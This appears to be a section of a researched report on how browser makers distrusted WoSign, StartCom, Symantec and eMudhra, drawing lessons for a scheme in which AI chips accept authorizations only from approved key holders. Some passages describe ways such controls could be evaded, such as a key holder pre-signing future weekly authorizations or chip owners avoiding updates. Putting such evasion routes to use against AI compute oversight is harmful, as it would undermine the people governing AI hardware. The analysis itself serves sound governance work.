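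Google used the same cutoff but was stricter about older certificates. Chrome 56, released in January 2017, accepted them only if they met Chrome's transparency-log rules or belonged to a limited set of domains known to be customers of the two CAs. Later versions accepted them only for sites on a list drawn from the million most popular, and Google kept shortening the list. Google's *Final removal of trust in WoSign and StartCom Certificates* (2017) announced that Chrome 61, due in mid-September 2017, would drop the list and reject all certificates from both CAs. Site owners had almost a year from the first announcement to switch to another CA.

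Apple's devices had no WoSign root, but they accepted WoSign's certificates because StartCom and Comodo had cross-signed one of WoSign's intermediate certificates. Apple (2016) announced around the start of October that it would stop trusting this intermediate, except for individual website certificates that had appeared in public logs by 19 September. In November someone pointed out that WoSign had a twin intermediate with a Chinese name, which Apple had not mentioned in its announcement. Apple also decided to block certificates dated 1 December 2016 or later from WoSign and StartCom roots, according to its *Lists of available trusted root certificates in watchOS*.

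### Trusting a cheat to write the date

Mozilla's cutoff relied on honest dates from a CA that it had just caught writing false ones. Mozilla admitted that the two companies could backdate certificates again to get around the cutoff. It accepted the risk because they had many customers, whose sites would have broken if it had rejected every certificate at once. Kathleen Wilson, who ran Mozilla's root program, explained in *Remediation Plan for WoSign and StartCom* (Wilson, 2016) that there were also too many certificates for Mozilla to use a list of exempted domains, as it had done with the Chinese CA CNNIC in 2015.

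Mozilla instead relied on a threat to stop trusting all the affected roots, immediately and permanently, if anyone found further backdating by any means. That would have made every remaining certificate useless in Firefox, so the two CAs had a strong reason not to backdate again. But the threat depended on someone noticing, and a certificate used only inside a company's private network might never have come to light. When asked how Mozilla would discover backdating, Markham joked that it couldn't give away all its secrets. Carrying out the threat would also have hurt thousands of site owners who had done nothing wrong.

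A better fix was at least partly available. In August Matt Palmer, a participant in the first public discussion, had proposed ignoring WoSign's start dates and using the earliest log receipt instead. Apple's exemption worked on a similar principle, since a CA could not make a certificate signed in October appear in a September log. This approach would hurt honest customers whose CA had not logged their certificates. WoSign had by then published more than 195,000 certificates from 2015 and the first half of 2016, but many of StartCom's older ones were probably missing from the logs.

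AI chips might avoid the problem. Browser makers kept accepting old certificates because some were valid for more than three years. A weekly chip authorization expires so soon that chips could reject all of a removed key holder's signatures, provided that a replacement was ready. The chips would have to reject the key itself rather than rely on a cutoff based on the date in the message, because a key holder expecting removal could sign authorizations for future weeks and give them to a favoured data centre.

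### The auditor's share of the blame

Mozilla also stopped accepting audits from Ernst & Young's Hong Kong office, which had audited WoSign. The auditors had missed rule violations that affected a large share of WoSign's certificates, including 15,211 that contained an advertisement. A screenshot in one of WoSign's own reports suggested that software on its validation server was nearly five years old, which an audit should also have caught. Wang argued that the bug behind the GitHub certificate was too technical for most auditors to find. That argument has some merit, since WoSign knew about the certificate and hadn't told its auditors.

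Markham said the ban was permanent and worldwide, but applied only to the Hong Kong office. Mozilla could not fine the firm or take away its licence, but it could make the office's reports worthless to any CA that wanted to be in Firefox, which gave other auditors a reason to check more carefully.

### WoSign's attempt to return

WoSign's largest shareholder, the Chinese security company Qihoo 360, tried to save both CAs. Its representatives met Mozilla in early October 2016. WoSign then announced that it would remove Wang as chief executive, and Qihoo promised to separate the two companies and asked browser makers to judge them individually, as SecurityWeek reported. Critics objected that judging them separately would set a bad precedent, because a CA could put its risky business in a subsidiary and give up only the subsidiary if caught.

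Mozilla imposed the same sanctions on WoSign and StartCom. WoSign could not reapply until at least June 2017, but StartCom could reapply sooner if it proved that WoSign controlled neither its staff nor its code. Wilson's conditions included a new outside audit, a full security review, log receipts in every certificate and a written ban on backdating by more than a day. Both also needed new roots, because nobody could be sure they had found all the bad certificates under the old ones.

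Wang effectively stayed in charge. He was still acting chief executive in November 2016, and by July 2017 he was chief operating officer, with no chief executive above him. That month, *WoSign new system passed Cure 53 system security audit* (Wu, 2017) announced that WoSign had met one of the conditions. Ryan Sleevi, who had worked on Mozilla's investigation, replied that the audited system could not comply with the Baseline Requirements without substantial changes. Wang answered that WoSign had not yet started its audit against those requirements. Another participant listed ten certificates that StartCom had issued in recent months in breach of the same requirements.

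Neither CA regained its trusted status. StartCom stopped issuing certificates at the start of 2018. WoSign renamed itself WoTrus and stayed in business by selling certificates that depend on other CAs' roots.

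## How was Symantec removed when so much of the web depended on it?

Symantec, an American security company, began selling certificates in 2010, when it bought VeriSign's certificate business for $1.28 billion, according to eWeek's *Symantec Selling SSL Certificate Business to DigiCert for $950M*. It sold them under several names, including VeriSign, Thawte, GeoTrust and RapidSSL. Browser makers lost confidence in all of these brands in 2017, but cutting them off immediately, as happened with DigiNotar, would have broken a large part of the web, so the removal took until the end of 2018.

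Estimates of how much of the web depended on Symantec varied with the measure used. In its first proposal for dealing with Symantec, Google said that the company had issued more than 30% of all valid certificates in January 2015, though its share had fallen since. Symantec's certificates also accounted for 42% of the certificate checks that Firefox made. Google warned that the 42% figure overstated the likely damage from removing Symantec, because a few very busy sites can account for many checks. Symantec said that it secured more than 80% of the world's e-commerce transactions, but didn't explain how it got that figure.

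### Test certificates for other people's websites

For years, Symantec's staff had tested their systems by issuing certificates for domain names that Symantec didn't own, including www.google.com. After Google complained in 2015, Symantec reported 23 such certificates affecting five organisations. According to *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015), Google then found more in a few minutes by checking the Certificate Transparency logs. Symantec searched again and reported another 164 certificates for 76 domains, plus 2,458 for domains that nobody had ever registered.

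The last group, certificates for unregistered domains, makes the problem look bigger than it was. A thief couldn't use one to impersonate an existing site, and the Baseline Requirements had allowed them until April 2014. The certificates for real sites were more serious because, as Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues* points out, Symantec's employees would have had access to the private keys. Symantec fired three people over the incident.

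Google was most worried that Symantec could not count its own mistakes, even after an audit. Google required Symantec to put every certificate it issued from 1 June 2016 in the public logs. Browsers later used that date to decide which certificates to reject first.

### Partners who signed in Symantec's name

In January 2017 someone posted a set of suspicious Symantec certificates on Mozilla's public mailing list. CrossCert, a South Korean company, had issued them. CrossCert and three other Symantec partners (Certisign, Certsuperior and Certisur) could check applicants and issue certificates from Symantec's own intermediate certificates. The certificates they issued didn't show which company had really issued them.

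CrossCert had issued certificates for domains it hadn't checked, and others with misspelled names or with "test" where the customer's details should have been. Its staff had sometimes overridden warnings in Symantec's system, and Symantec had no procedure for reviewing the overrides. Symantec relied on outside audits of its partners, but these had gaps. CrossCert had cut the scope of its audit to save money, and Symantec didn't notice until 2017. Certisur had apparently never been audited against the Baseline Requirements, and Certsuperior used an unlicensed auditor until 2016. Mozilla considered it luck that the other partners had not done what CrossCert did.

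Google and Symantec then disagreed about how many certificates were affected. Google wrote that the count had grown from an initial 127 to "at least 30,000". Symantec replied that the number was 127 and that those certificates had harmed no consumers, Silicon UK reported. Google didn't break its figure down, but it matches the totals on Mozilla's list, more than 10,000 certificates issued by CrossCert and more than 20,000 by the other partners. So Google was apparently counting every certificate that depended on the partners' checks, while Symantec was counting only those with a confirmed fault.

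Google was wrong to describe all 30,000 certificates as misissued, since most probably named the right owner. But Symantec's count of 127 was only a minimum, because CrossCert's records of its telephone checks were incomplete and Symantec reviewed the other partners' certificates using logs the partners had kept. A browser maker deciding what to accept needs to know how many certificates nobody can vouch for, so the larger figure was more useful.

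In *Symantec Conclusions and Next Steps* (Markham, 2017), Mozilla rated six of the problems it listed as major. Several arose because Symantec let other organizations sign certificates under its authority. For example, the bank UniCredit ran an intermediate under a Symantec root without the required audit, and issued another certificate after Symantec had told it to stop. Symantec had also cross-signed part of the US government's certificate system, so browsers apparently accepted certificates from the whole system. An AI key holder could create the same problem by letting contractors or regional offices sign for it, because a chip would check only that the signature was valid.

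Mozilla called Symantec's decision to close the partner programme swift and comprehensive, and struck out two allegations for lack of evidence. Mozilla had received audit reports listing some of these failures but had not objected at the time.

### Four months of bargaining

Google's first proposal, on 23 March 2017, was to gradually shorten the lifetime Chrome accepted for Symantec's certificates, from 33 months in Chrome 59 to nine months in Chrome 64, due in January 2018. Customers with longer certificates would need new ones, and Symantec would have to check their details again. For at least a year, Chrome would also stop giving Symantec's premium certificates special treatment. But Symantec could keep issuing nine-month certificates from its existing systems.

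Site owners objected that Google was punishing them for Symantec's mistakes. One developer pointed out that the plan was gradual only for the web as a whole, since each site would work normally until a new version of Chrome broke it. He suggested warnings that became more severe with each version. Google had considered and rejected this because the browser would keep sending private data, such as login cookies, over connections it no longer trusted.

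Symantec's counter-offer of 26 April was mostly extra audits, plus an option to buy three-month certificates. Symantec argued that large customers depended on its roots in ways they had not fully documented. Some had devices or mobile apps that accepted only Symantec's certificates, and would have to rewrite the software. Richard Wang of WoSign supported the offer, saying from experience that distrust was "disastrous" for a CA and its customers. Another participant thought Symantec was in effect claiming to be too big to fail. He suggested phasing out all the old roots while Symantec started again with new ones.

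Google moved in that direction on 19 May, a week after meeting Symantec. Markham (2017) passed the new plan on to Mozilla's mailing list in *Google Plan for Symantec posted*. Under the plan, Symantec would build a new system and ask browser makers to accept it. Until they did, one or more independent CAs would check Symantec's applicants and issue its certificates. Google would treat any mistake by such a CA as a mistake by both companies, so the CA would risk its own place in the root store. In return, Google dropped the nine-month limit and the penalty for premium certificates.

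Kathleen Wilson of Mozilla doubted that outside CAs would solve the problem, because her worst concerns were about the outside companies that had issued certificates for Symantec. She would have preferred Symantec's own staff to do the checks under closer audit. Her objection makes sense, but the old partners had worked under Symantec's supervision, whereas the new CA would take full responsibility for its own checks.

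The remaining dispute was mostly about dates. Google wanted the independent CA to start by 8 August 2017. *Symantec Update on SubCA Proposal* (Medin, 2017) asked for 1 December. Symantec said checking applicants on its scale took hundreds of people and the hardware modules for the new keys would take four to five weeks to arrive. It also wanted browsers to keep accepting its older certificates until May 2018, and preferably until February 2019, because customers would have to replace more than 234,000 of them early. Eric Mill, a participant in the discussion, replied that waiting until 2019 was close to doing nothing, since almost all the certificates would have expired by then.

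Gervase Markham of Mozilla proposed that browsers reject Symantec certificates issued before 1 June 2016 starting on 1 December 2017, and the rest starting on 1 November 2018. The older certificates were the greater risk because nobody had a complete list of them, while the newer ones were in the public logs. Customers in a hurry could immediately swap an old certificate for a nearly identical logged one, but they would have to replace it again later. Symantec did not want its customers to replace certificates twice, and still called the whole plan "unnecessary and unwarranted".

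Google announced its final dates on 27 July, and Markham (2017) relayed them with Google's reasons in *Final Decision by Google on Symantec*. Google kept the two stages but put the first in April 2018, mainly because many companies freeze changes to their websites around the end of the year. Mozilla had wanted to start sooner but followed Google's schedule.

### The stages of removal

Chrome 62 (October 2017) and Firefox 58 (January 2018) showed warnings that only web developers were likely to see. According to Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* and Mozilla's announcements, the browsers then rejected certificates in the following order.

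| Certificates from Symantec's old systems | Chrome | Firefox |
|---|---|---|
| Issued after 1 December 2017 | Chrome 65, March 2018 | No separate stage |
| Issued before 1 June 2016 | Chrome 66, April 2018 | Firefox 60, May 2018 |
| All the rest | Chrome 70, from October 2018 | Firefox 64, December 2018 (planned for Firefox 63, October) |

This order also reduced the problem of false dates that WoSign had exposed. Chrome 66 would have rejected any new certificate that Symantec backdated to before June 2016, and if Symantec had chosen a later false date, the log receipt that Chrome required would have revealed the backdating.

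### How DigiCert took over the customers

Symantec never built its new system. On 2 August 2017, six days after Google announced the final dates, Symantec agreed to sell its certificate business to DigiCert, another American CA, which would also serve as the independent CA. When the sale closed on 31 October, Symantec received $950 million in cash and about 30% of DigiCert's shares.

The sale to DigiCert could have become a way around the removal. In its *Statement on DigiCert’s Proposed Purchase of Symantec’s CA* (2017), Mozilla said that trust does not automatically pass from one organisation to another. It noted that the seller's managers end up running the combined company after some mergers, and said a CA should not escape a sanction by continuing to operate under a buyer's name. DigiCert's own chief executive stayed in charge, and browser makers kept to their plan for the old roots.

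DigiCert took over checking and issuing Symantec's certificates on 1 December 2017 and offered customers free replacements that lasted until their old certificates would have expired. Under the plan, DigiCert could rely on Symantec's earlier checks if it limited the new certificates to 13 months. In *DigiCert-Symantec Root Transition Information*, a public record of the move, Jeremy Rowley of DigiCert said the company did not intend to reuse those checks for website certificates (Rowley).

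Wherever possible, DigiCert issued the replacements under roots that browsers already accepted, so no browser had to add a new one. Customers with older equipment were harder to move. Some had devices that accepted only a particular Symantec root. Others had software that could install a new website certificate but not the new intermediate that came with it. DigiCert gave these customers several options:

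- For systems that still needed browsers to accept them, it used two of its own roots that Symantec's roots had cross-signed.
- For systems that needed a Symantec root but had no browser users, it created a separate root that browsers would not accept.
- Customers who could use neither could get certificates from the old hierarchy until early 2018.

DigiCert could take on Symantec's customers within months because browsers already trusted its root certificates. A successor could take over from a removed AI key holder in a similar way, but only if the chips already accepted its key or could be updated to accept it.

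### What still broke near the deadlines

The first stage went fairly smoothly. Mozilla reported in *Distrust of Symantec TLS Certificates* (March 2018) that about 1% of the million most popular sites still had certificates that Firefox 60 would reject. Just before Firefox 60's release on 9 May, the figure was below 0.15%.

The final stage affected more sites. At the end of July 2018, 3.5% of the top million sites still had certificates due for rejection that autumn, according to Mozilla. On 11 September, *Majority of Companies Prepared for Upcoming Chrome 70 Distrust* (Rowley, 2018) gave DigiCert's estimate as 1 to 2%. A month later the figure was still well over 1%, or more than 10,000 sites, and Mozilla postponed the change from Firefox 63 to Firefox 64. Mozilla's *Delaying Further Symantec TLS Certificate Distrust* suggested that these sites either hadn't heard about the deadline or were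 waiting until the last moment, even though replacements were free.

Google went ahead with Chrome 70, as The Register (2018) reported, but Chrome rejected the certificates for only a small percentage of users at first and took several weeks to extend the change to everyone. Site owners could therefore learn of the problem from a few complaints before they lost all their Chrome visitors. Test versions of both browsers had already been rejecting the certificates for weeks, which also prompted many owners to act.

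By then, site owners had been given almost 15 months' notice of Google's final dates. More time probably wouldn't have helped those who were waiting for the deadline much. Large AI data centres would be easier to reach because there are far fewer of them.

### Why Google's and Apple's intermediates survived

Eight intermediate CAs under Symantec's roots, one run by Google and seven by Apple, continued to work after the deadlines. *Mozilla's Plan for Symantec Roots* (Markham, 2017) gives the reason that nobody had questioned how the two companies ran them. The companies' products might accept only certificates under a Symantec root, and Mozilla thought a year was far too short to test devices and negotiate with another CA. Mozilla also invited any other company in the same position to come forward.

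Mozilla chose to leave three GeoTrust roots in its root store and write code that made Firefox reject everything under them except the eight intermediates. It didn't add the intermediates to the store directly because it feared that people would come to treat them as permanent. David Illsley, a participant in the discussion, warned that other software also uses Mozilla's list of roots and would continue to trust everything under those three if its developers didn't copy the special code. In 2020, Mozilla was still working out how to remove its remaining Symantec roots.

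The exemption for Google's and Apple's intermediates was awkward because both companies also decide which CAs their own software accepts. But it was consistent with removing Symantec over how Symantec and its partners had checked applicants. Keeping the intermediates did not let Symantec resume issuing certificates.

### Was Google judging a competitor?

Symantec called Google's statements "exaggerated and misleading" and complained that Google had singled it out when all major CAs had made mistakes, according to CircleID (2017). It also said that it had closed its partner programme, a step other CAs had not taken. The complaint had some basis, since Mozilla acknowledges in its list that other CAs had accidentally issued SHA-1 certificates after the deadline, and that the CA IdenTrust had cross-signed the same US government system. Google answered that Symantec had shown a pattern over several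 years and had repeatedly failed to disclose what it knew.

Others suspected a commercial motive, since Google was starting its own CA in early 2017. On the forum of Let's Encrypt, a free CA, one user asked, half joking, whether this explained the proposal. Another thought Symantec's failure to follow the Baseline Requirements was a more likely reason. Google was also, in a sense, a Symantec customer, since its own intermediate depended on a Symantec root.

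The outcome does not suggest that Google was trying to win Symantec's customers. Those customers could move to any trusted CA, and DigiCert bought the business. Mozilla, which sells no certificates, investigated in public and reached much the same conclusion as Google. It wanted to reject the older certificates more than four months earlier than Google did. Symantec confirmed the facts on Mozilla's list, though not Google's interpretation of them.

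Google still had a conflict of interest, even if it didn't act on it. It ran the most widely used browser, had an interest in a rival CA and made the final decision on the dates. Google started with Chrome's normal public process for changing features, but skipped its last approval step and treated the matter as a product decision. Mozilla's separate investigation is the main reason to believe the result was fair. If one AI company or chip maker could remove a key holder on its own, there might be no such check.

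### Did size buy leniency or only time?

Browsers still removed Symantec, but more slowly than WoSign. Chrome rejected all of WoSign's certificates about 13 months after Google learned of the GitHub certificate, and all of Symantec's about 21 months after the post about CrossCert. The difference was proportionally larger for new certificates. Browsers rejected those that WoSign issued after 21 October 2016, about two months after the investigation began, while Symantec could keep issuing from its old systems for more than ten months after the post. Google said that removing Symantec suddenly would break too many sites. But Symantec's size doesn't fully explain the delay, because WoSign had cheated deliberately and nobody had shown that Symantec had.

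Hanno Böck, a technology journalist, called the final plan "significantly milder" than Google's first proposal. It was milder for customers, who got more time and kept their premium certificates, but harsher for Symantec in one important respect. The first proposal would have let Symantec keep issuing certificates under its existing roots, but the final plan ended that and stopped Symantec from checking applicants itself. Symantec's owners still did far better than DigiNotar's because they had a large customer base to sell.

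The extra time also left users at risk. Chrome accepted Symantec's unlogged older certificates for 15 months after the CrossCert discovery. No one is known to have used them in an attack, but without logs an attack would have been hard to detect.

Under Buterin's three-signature rule, every AI key holder would be harder to remove than Symantec was. Symantec's customers could get certificates from another authority, but removing a key holder without a replacement ready would stop every chip within a week.

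## How fast can a compromised signer be cut off today?

Browser makers could take more than a year to remove Symantec partly because nobody had evidence that outsiders held its keys. That is far too long when outsiders can use a CA's key. In October 2026, a researcher showed that anyone could work out eight private keys belonging to eMudhra, a CA based in Bengaluru. Chrome and Firefox stopped accepting the keys the same day. Much other software kept accepting them until someone updated it, and some probably still does.

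### Three ways to stop accepting a key

The oldest method is the revocation list, a signed file in which a CA publishes the serial numbers of certificates it has cancelled. Each certificate normally contains the address of the list that covers it. A program opening a connection can download the list, verify the CA's signature on it and look for the certificate's serial number. The CA cancels an intermediate certificate by adding its serial number to a list signed with the root key.

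Revoking certificates works only if the CA knows which ones to revoke, and DigiNotar did not. It also depends on the program that checks the certificate. Many programs never download revocation lists, and many of those that do will accept the certificate if the download fails. An attacker who can intercept someone's connection to a bank can usually block the download too.

For this reason, browser makers also send out their own block lists. Chrome regularly downloads a small file called a CRLSet, which can block a public key as well as individual certificates. Firefox has had a similar list, OneCRL, since 2015, mainly for intermediate certificates. Both take effect without the user updating or restarting the browser. They are small because they leave out most of the ordinary website certificates that CAs revoke.

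Mozilla's newer system, CRLite, is meant to cover those as well, so its main difficulty is the size of the data. The original design compresses the data with filters, which never miss an entry but sometimes report one that isn't there. Suppose CAs have revoked 10,000 certificates and another million are valid. A filter with a 1% error rate flags all 10,000 revoked certificates and about 10,000 valid ones. A second filter stores those valid ones as exceptions, but it also wrongly matches about 100 of the revoked certificates. A third filter stores these 100, and so on until no errors are left. Mozilla can find all the errors in advance because the Certificate Transparency logs list the certificates that Firefox might encounter.

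Mozilla began building CRLite in 2020, but its files were too large to be practical, according to Feisty Duck's *Mozilla fixes certificate revocation checking*. Mike Hamburg presented a more compact method in 2022 that solved this problem, and Mozilla scheduled the full desktop launch for Firefox 137 in April 2025. Later that year, hanno reported in *Revoked certificates not added to CRLite* that CRLite was missing a certificate that its CA had revoked because of a compromised key. A site on a Kenyan government domain was still using the certificate. Mozilla fixed the bug.

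The third method is to delete the CA's root from the root store and send out the new store in a software update. This cuts off every certificate under the root, including those that honest site owners depend on, but machines that never install the update continue to trust the root.

### Private keys as small as 4

eMudhra's eight keys were for a signature scheme based on an elliptic curve called P-384. The private key is a number d, and the public key is d × G, where G is a fixed point on the curve and the multiplication means adding G to itself d times under the curve's special rules. Computing d × G is easy. Working back to d is impractical if d is a random 384-bit number, because there are about 10^115 possibilities.

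Each of eMudhra's private keys was a number below 256. To find one, an attacker could multiply the curve's base point, G, by 1, 2, 3 and upward until the result matched the public key in the certificate, which would take at most 255 steps. *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds* (Helme, 2026) describes doing this on a laptop in less than a second. The keys were 4, 56, 66, 115, 155, 156, 230 and 237. The certificates passed every standard format check because even a small multiple such as 4 × G is a valid point on the curve.

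Six of the eight keys belonged to intermediate certificates for websites. The other two were for signing software, which lets a computer tell who published a program. eMudhra had made all eight in April 2025, and Sectigo, a larger CA, had cross-signed them a month later.

According to Free Press Journal's *eMudhra Apologises After Weak Keys Expose Eight Certificate Authorities* (2026), the company blamed a script error that created weak keys alongside the intended ones. The error occurred during a key ceremony, the formal and supposedly well-witnessed procedure in which a CA creates its keys. The weak public keys then ended up in the certificates.

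### From the report to the blocks

The researcher, who goes by Wayne, signed the message "We have a problem here - Wayne" with each of the eight private keys and sent the results to the root programs. *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026), a website about the incident, offers the same files for download. The root programs could verify the signatures with eMudhra's public keys, so they had proof within moments without needing the company's confirmation. At DigiNotar, by contrast, investigators had to use damaged logs to work out what the intruder had signed.

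The times below come from Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026) and Mozilla's announcement, *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates*, by Dennis Jackson.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 October, 18:05 UTC | Google receives the report |
| 17 October, 20:06 UTC | Mozilla receives the report |
| 17 October, evening | Chrome blocks the eight keys through a CRLSet |
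| 17 October, 22:59 UTC | Mozilla finishes blocking the certificates through OneCRL |
| 19 October | Apple blocks them, and other operators of root stores get a private warning |
| 20 October | Microsoft blocks them, and Mozilla makes the problem public and removes eMudhra's root from the list it shares with other software |
| 22 October | eMudhra announces that it is leaving the business |
| 16 November | Chrome and Firefox cutoff for new certificates under eMudhra's other root |

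Mozilla took 2 hours and 53 minutes on a Saturday evening to put its block in place. Helme says Chrome's block came a few hours before Mozilla's, so Google must have taken less than five hours. eMudhra's chairman, V. Srinivasan, said the company revoked the certificates within 14 hours of the discovery (Greig, 2026, *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident*). That is quick for a CA, but both browsers had probably acted already.

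Chrome blocked the keys themselves, which also avoided the cross-signing problem that had delayed the removal of DigiNotar. Each weak key appeared in two certificates, one from eMudhra and one from Sectigo. eMudhra could revoke only its own certificate, but blocking the key covered both.

The decision was also unusually easy for the browser makers because the public logs contained no website certificates issued from the weak keys. Blocking those keys would not break any known public website. If eMudhra's keys had been in heavy use, as Symantec's were, blocking them in three hours would have been much harder.

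### Eighteen months without an alarm

Blocking was much faster in the eMudhra case than in the DigiNotar case. In 2011, Mozilla needed two updates and eight days after the public alarm to block DigiNotar's certificates, including the cross-signed ones. But the eMudhra compromise took far longer to discover: its keys had been exposed for at least 535 days, whereas DigiNotar's first false certificate was 50 days old when the alarm came.

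DigiNotar's attackers exposed themselves by intercepting people's mail, while nobody is known to have misused eMudhra's keys. DigiNotar found its break-in after nine days and hid it, but eMudhra seems not to have known that it had a problem. Still, the two cases suggest that faster blocking is of limited help if a key can stay compromised for a year and a half before anyone looks.

eMudhra had a chance to find the weak keys within weeks. On 29 May 2025 it published revocation lists for six of its intermediates, and the signatures on them were invalid. Sectigo noticed and sent an email on 3 June, but eMudhra's filters quarantined it. Sectigo wrote again on 5 June, and eMudhra confirmed the fault the next day. In its incident report on Mozilla Bugzilla (2025), Mozilla's public bug tracker, eMudhra said that it had signed the lists with an incorrect key configuration. It filed a second report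 on why it had not answered Sectigo in time, and attributed that to a gap in how it monitored such messages.

Mozilla's main record of the 2026 incident, Mozilla Bugzilla's *eMudhra* (2026), links back to the invalid signatures. The most likely connection is that eMudhra signed the lists with the strong keys, while the certificates contained the public halves of the weak ones, so the signatures could never have matched. If so, eMudhra's explanation was close to the truth, and checking why the certificates contained different keys might have exposed the problem 16 months earlier.

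Mozilla closed the 2025 report as fixed about two months after it opened. If the six intermediates were among the eight with weak keys, and the corrected lists passed the check, eMudhra must have signed the lists with the weak keys, since no other signature would have matched the certificates. In that case, the company would have used a private key such as the number 4 without noticing.

Two independent audits also missed the flaw, according to the company. An auditor who only read the ceremony's paperwork and checked that the certificates were well formed would have found nothing wrong. Trying the first few hundred possible keys would have taken less than a second, but only an auditor who thought of that test would have run it. An outsider raised the alarm, as with DigiNotar and WoSign.

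### Did anyone use the keys?

Srinivasan said the incident had caused no compromises or data breaches. Good evidence supports this for users of the main browsers. Chrome, Firefox, Edge and Safari accept a website certificate only if it comes with receipts from public logs, and no certificate from the weak keys appeared in those logs. An attacker could have forged one and submitted it to a log, but that would have left a public record.

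This evidence doesn't cover programs that don't require log receipts, because someone could have used a forged certificate against one of them without leaving a trace in any log. *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* says that nobody knows whether attackers did this. The logs are meant for website certificates, so they also reveal little about the two software-signing keys. CERT-In, the Indian government's computer emergency team, warned that attackers could make malicious programs appear to come from a trusted publisher.

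The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology was more reassuring than its own emergency team. It set up a special team to investigate on 21 October and called the effect on India "very limited", according to The New Indian Express' *Government sets up special team to probe eMudhra security incident* (2026). It also accused some social media accounts of fear mongering. The ministry was right, at least, that the digital signatures recognised by Indian law, which eMudhra also sells, run on a separate system that the weak keys did not affect. Officials said they would ask other operators whether they had similar problems, according to IANS's *MeitY launches probe into eMudhra certificate incident; CERT-In issues mitigation advisory* (2026).

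### The cost of removing the roots

Blocking eight unused intermediates caused no disruption, but removing the root above them was disruptive because working websites used other certificates under it. Jackson warned that people using other software with Mozilla's root list would be unable to reach some servers until those servers switched to a different certificate chain. Google planned to drop the same root in version 43 of Chrome's root store, which would stop some legitimate certificates from working unless their owners replaced them, according to EconoTimes' *India Forms Team to Probe eMudhra’s Weak Certificate Keys* (2026).

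Indian government sites were among those that stopped loading. Firefox users reported security errors at tec.gov.in, the site of the government's telecoms engineering centre, and at udyamregistration.gov.in, where small businesses register. Mozilla closed both reports as duplicates of the main eMudhra report. Government sources had described the effect on Indian websites as limited and temporary. Two reports are too few to refute that, but an outage at a national business register still matters.

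On 22 October eMudhra (2026) announced that its board had decided to withdraw "voluntarily" from the global business in website certificates. Srinivasan said the business brought in only 1% of revenue and that compliance requirements had made it costly, and he blamed "social media amplification" for the scrutiny. "Voluntarily" overstates how free the choice was, since Mozilla had removed one of the company's roots two days earlier and Google was reviewing whether to keep the rest. The small share of revenue helps explain why eMudhra gave up so easily, whereas Symantec had bargained for months.

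eMudhra promised to keep its revocation services running until every certificate had expired or its owner had replaced it. This is an important commitment, because a CA that simply shut down would leave nobody to cancel its remaining certificates.

The browser makers gave customers under eMudhra's other main root, G1, more time. In a later update to its public statement, eMudhra gave 16 November 2026 as the cutoff in both Chrome and Firefox. The browsers apply the cutoff to the date of the log receipt, much as Matt Palmer had suggested for WoSign. Google had used the same method against other CAs in 2025, and explained in *Upcoming change for CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* that certificates with a log receipt from before the cutoff would keep working. Since new website certificates now last at most 200 days, the remaining G1 certificates should all expire by June 2027.

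The trouble continued in November. Around the 12th, iTnews' *eMudhra fiasco widens* reported the revocation of eight more CAs and Microsoft's withdrawal of trust.

### Software that went on accepting the keys

Many programs besides browsers check certificates, including the download tool curl and programs written in Python, Go, Java or Node.js that make secure connections. Helme says most of these programs remained exposed because they take their list of roots from a file on the computer, don't check for revocation by default, and don't ask for log receipts. So it made no difference to them when eMudhra and Sectigo revoked the certificates.

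An attacker with a forged certificate could do worse than show users a false website. Many tools install or update themselves by running a script downloaded over a secure connection, with no other check on where it came from. An attacker who intercepted the download could run any code on the machine, often with full administrator rights. Companies' automated systems for building software are also attractive targets because they download code constantly and store passwords and signing keys.

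Jackson's advice to the operators of other root stores depended on what their software could do. If it always checked for revocation and rejected certificates when the check failed, they needed to do nothing. If it could block individual intermediates, they should send out a block immediately. If it could do neither, they should consider removing the roots that had signed the weak certificates, as Mozilla did in NSS, the software library containing its root list. Many Linux systems and other products copy that list, so Mozilla removed the root there even though Firefox users were already protected.

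Removing eMudhra's root was not enough for software that also accepted Sectigo's, because of the cross-signed certificates. The incident website offers separate test addresses for the two routes, so administrators can check whether a program rejects both.

Developers released fixes quickly once they knew. A new version of certifi, the root list that many Python programs use, was dated 19 October, a day before the public announcement. The curl project's list followed on the 20th. Debian, Ubuntu, Go and Node.js also released patched versions, but the incident website still listed those for the operating system FreeBSD and the JavaScript runtime Bun as pending.

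A published fix protects only the systems on which it has been installed. Brian Fox, co-founder of the security company Sonatype, told Greig that dozens of products contain their own root lists, each of which may need a separate update, and that most organisations have no inventory of them. He expected old releases, forgotten containers (packaged copies of software with everything it needs to run) and embedded devices to remain exposed longest. The weak intermediates were not due to expire until April 2040, so an outdated program that never checks for revocation could keep accepting them for more than 13 years.

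Ivezic (2026), in *eMudhra CA Key Failure Is a Q-Day Rehearsal for Web PKI*, also expected Linux systems and connected devices to take years. He compared the incident to "Q-Day", when a quantum computer could work out private keys from public ones. The comparison is useful, but it makes the present system look better than it is, because browser makers only had to block eight keys that no public website was using. Q-Day would require replacing an algorithm that many CAs rely on.

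Removing a signer affects only the machines that receive the update and apply it. Chrome and Firefox can cut off a signer within hours because they contact their makers' servers frequently and accept new block lists automatically. An AI chip that stores its list of accepted keys in firmware would be more like an old copy of curl, which keeps trusting a removed signer until someone updates its list, and the chip's owner might have reasons to avoid the update.

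## How would anyone notice that an AI key holder was misbehaving?

Distrust can't start until somebody notices a problem. Google and Mozilla blocked eMudhra's weak keys within hours of hearing about them, but by then anyone could have been using the keys for a year and a half. Browsers can automatically reject some kinds of bad certificate, but *Another CA Fails the Turing Test?* points out that no technical control inherently stops a CA from signing a certificate for interception. The web therefore relies on people catching false certificates afterwards, mainly through Certificate Transparency (CT), a system of public logs of the certificates CAs have signed. A similar log could record AI key holders' signatures.

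### How a certificate gets into a log

1. The CA prepares a pre-certificate, which has the same details as the planned certificate but which browsers won't accept, and sends it to a log.
2. The log's operator sends back a signed receipt (formally, a signed certificate timestamp) with the time of submission. With it, the operator promises to add the certificate to the log within a fixed period, traditionally up to 24 hours.
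3. The CA collects receipts from at least two logs, puts them into the final certificate and signs it.
4. The operators add the entry and regularly publish a signed summary of everything in their logs.
5. Programs called monitors download the new entries. A site owner can run one, or pay a company to send an alert whenever a certificate for the owner's domain appears.
6. A browser visiting the site checks the receipts and refuses the certificate if they are missing or invalid.

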